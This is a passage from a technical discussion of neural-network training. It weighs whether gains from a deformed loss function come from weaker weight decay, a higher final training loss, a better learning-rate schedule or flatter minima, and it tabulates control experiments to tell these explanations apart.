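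The better test accuracy may come from weaker weight decay rather than flatness. A large slope factor weakens weight decay relative to the loss gradient. The group's networks may have had too much weight decay or too little. If they had too much, almost any function with a large slope factor at low losses would help.

Better test accuracy could come from a higher final training loss rather than from flatness. Longer steps at low loss keep the weights from settling, so the network may end up less confident, much as it does with flooding. This could help a large network that memorises its training images, but it is unlikely to explain the results for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-100, where the deformation function with the higher training loss did worse.

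These explanations predict different results in experiments that nobody seems to have run:

| Explanation | Extra run | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better schedule | Original loss, with the learning rate multiplied and the weight decay divided by the deformed run's average slope factor in each epoch | Matches the deformed run |
| Weaker weight decay | Deformed loss, with the penalty multiplied by s(L) at every step | The gain disappears |
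| Higher training loss | Original loss, flooded at the deformed run's final training loss | Matches the deformed run |
| Flatness | Original loss, then optimum shifting until the minimum is as flat as the deformed run's | Matches the deformed run |

The last row needs a flatness measure that accounts for the norm of the weights, and the two networks should have similar training losses.
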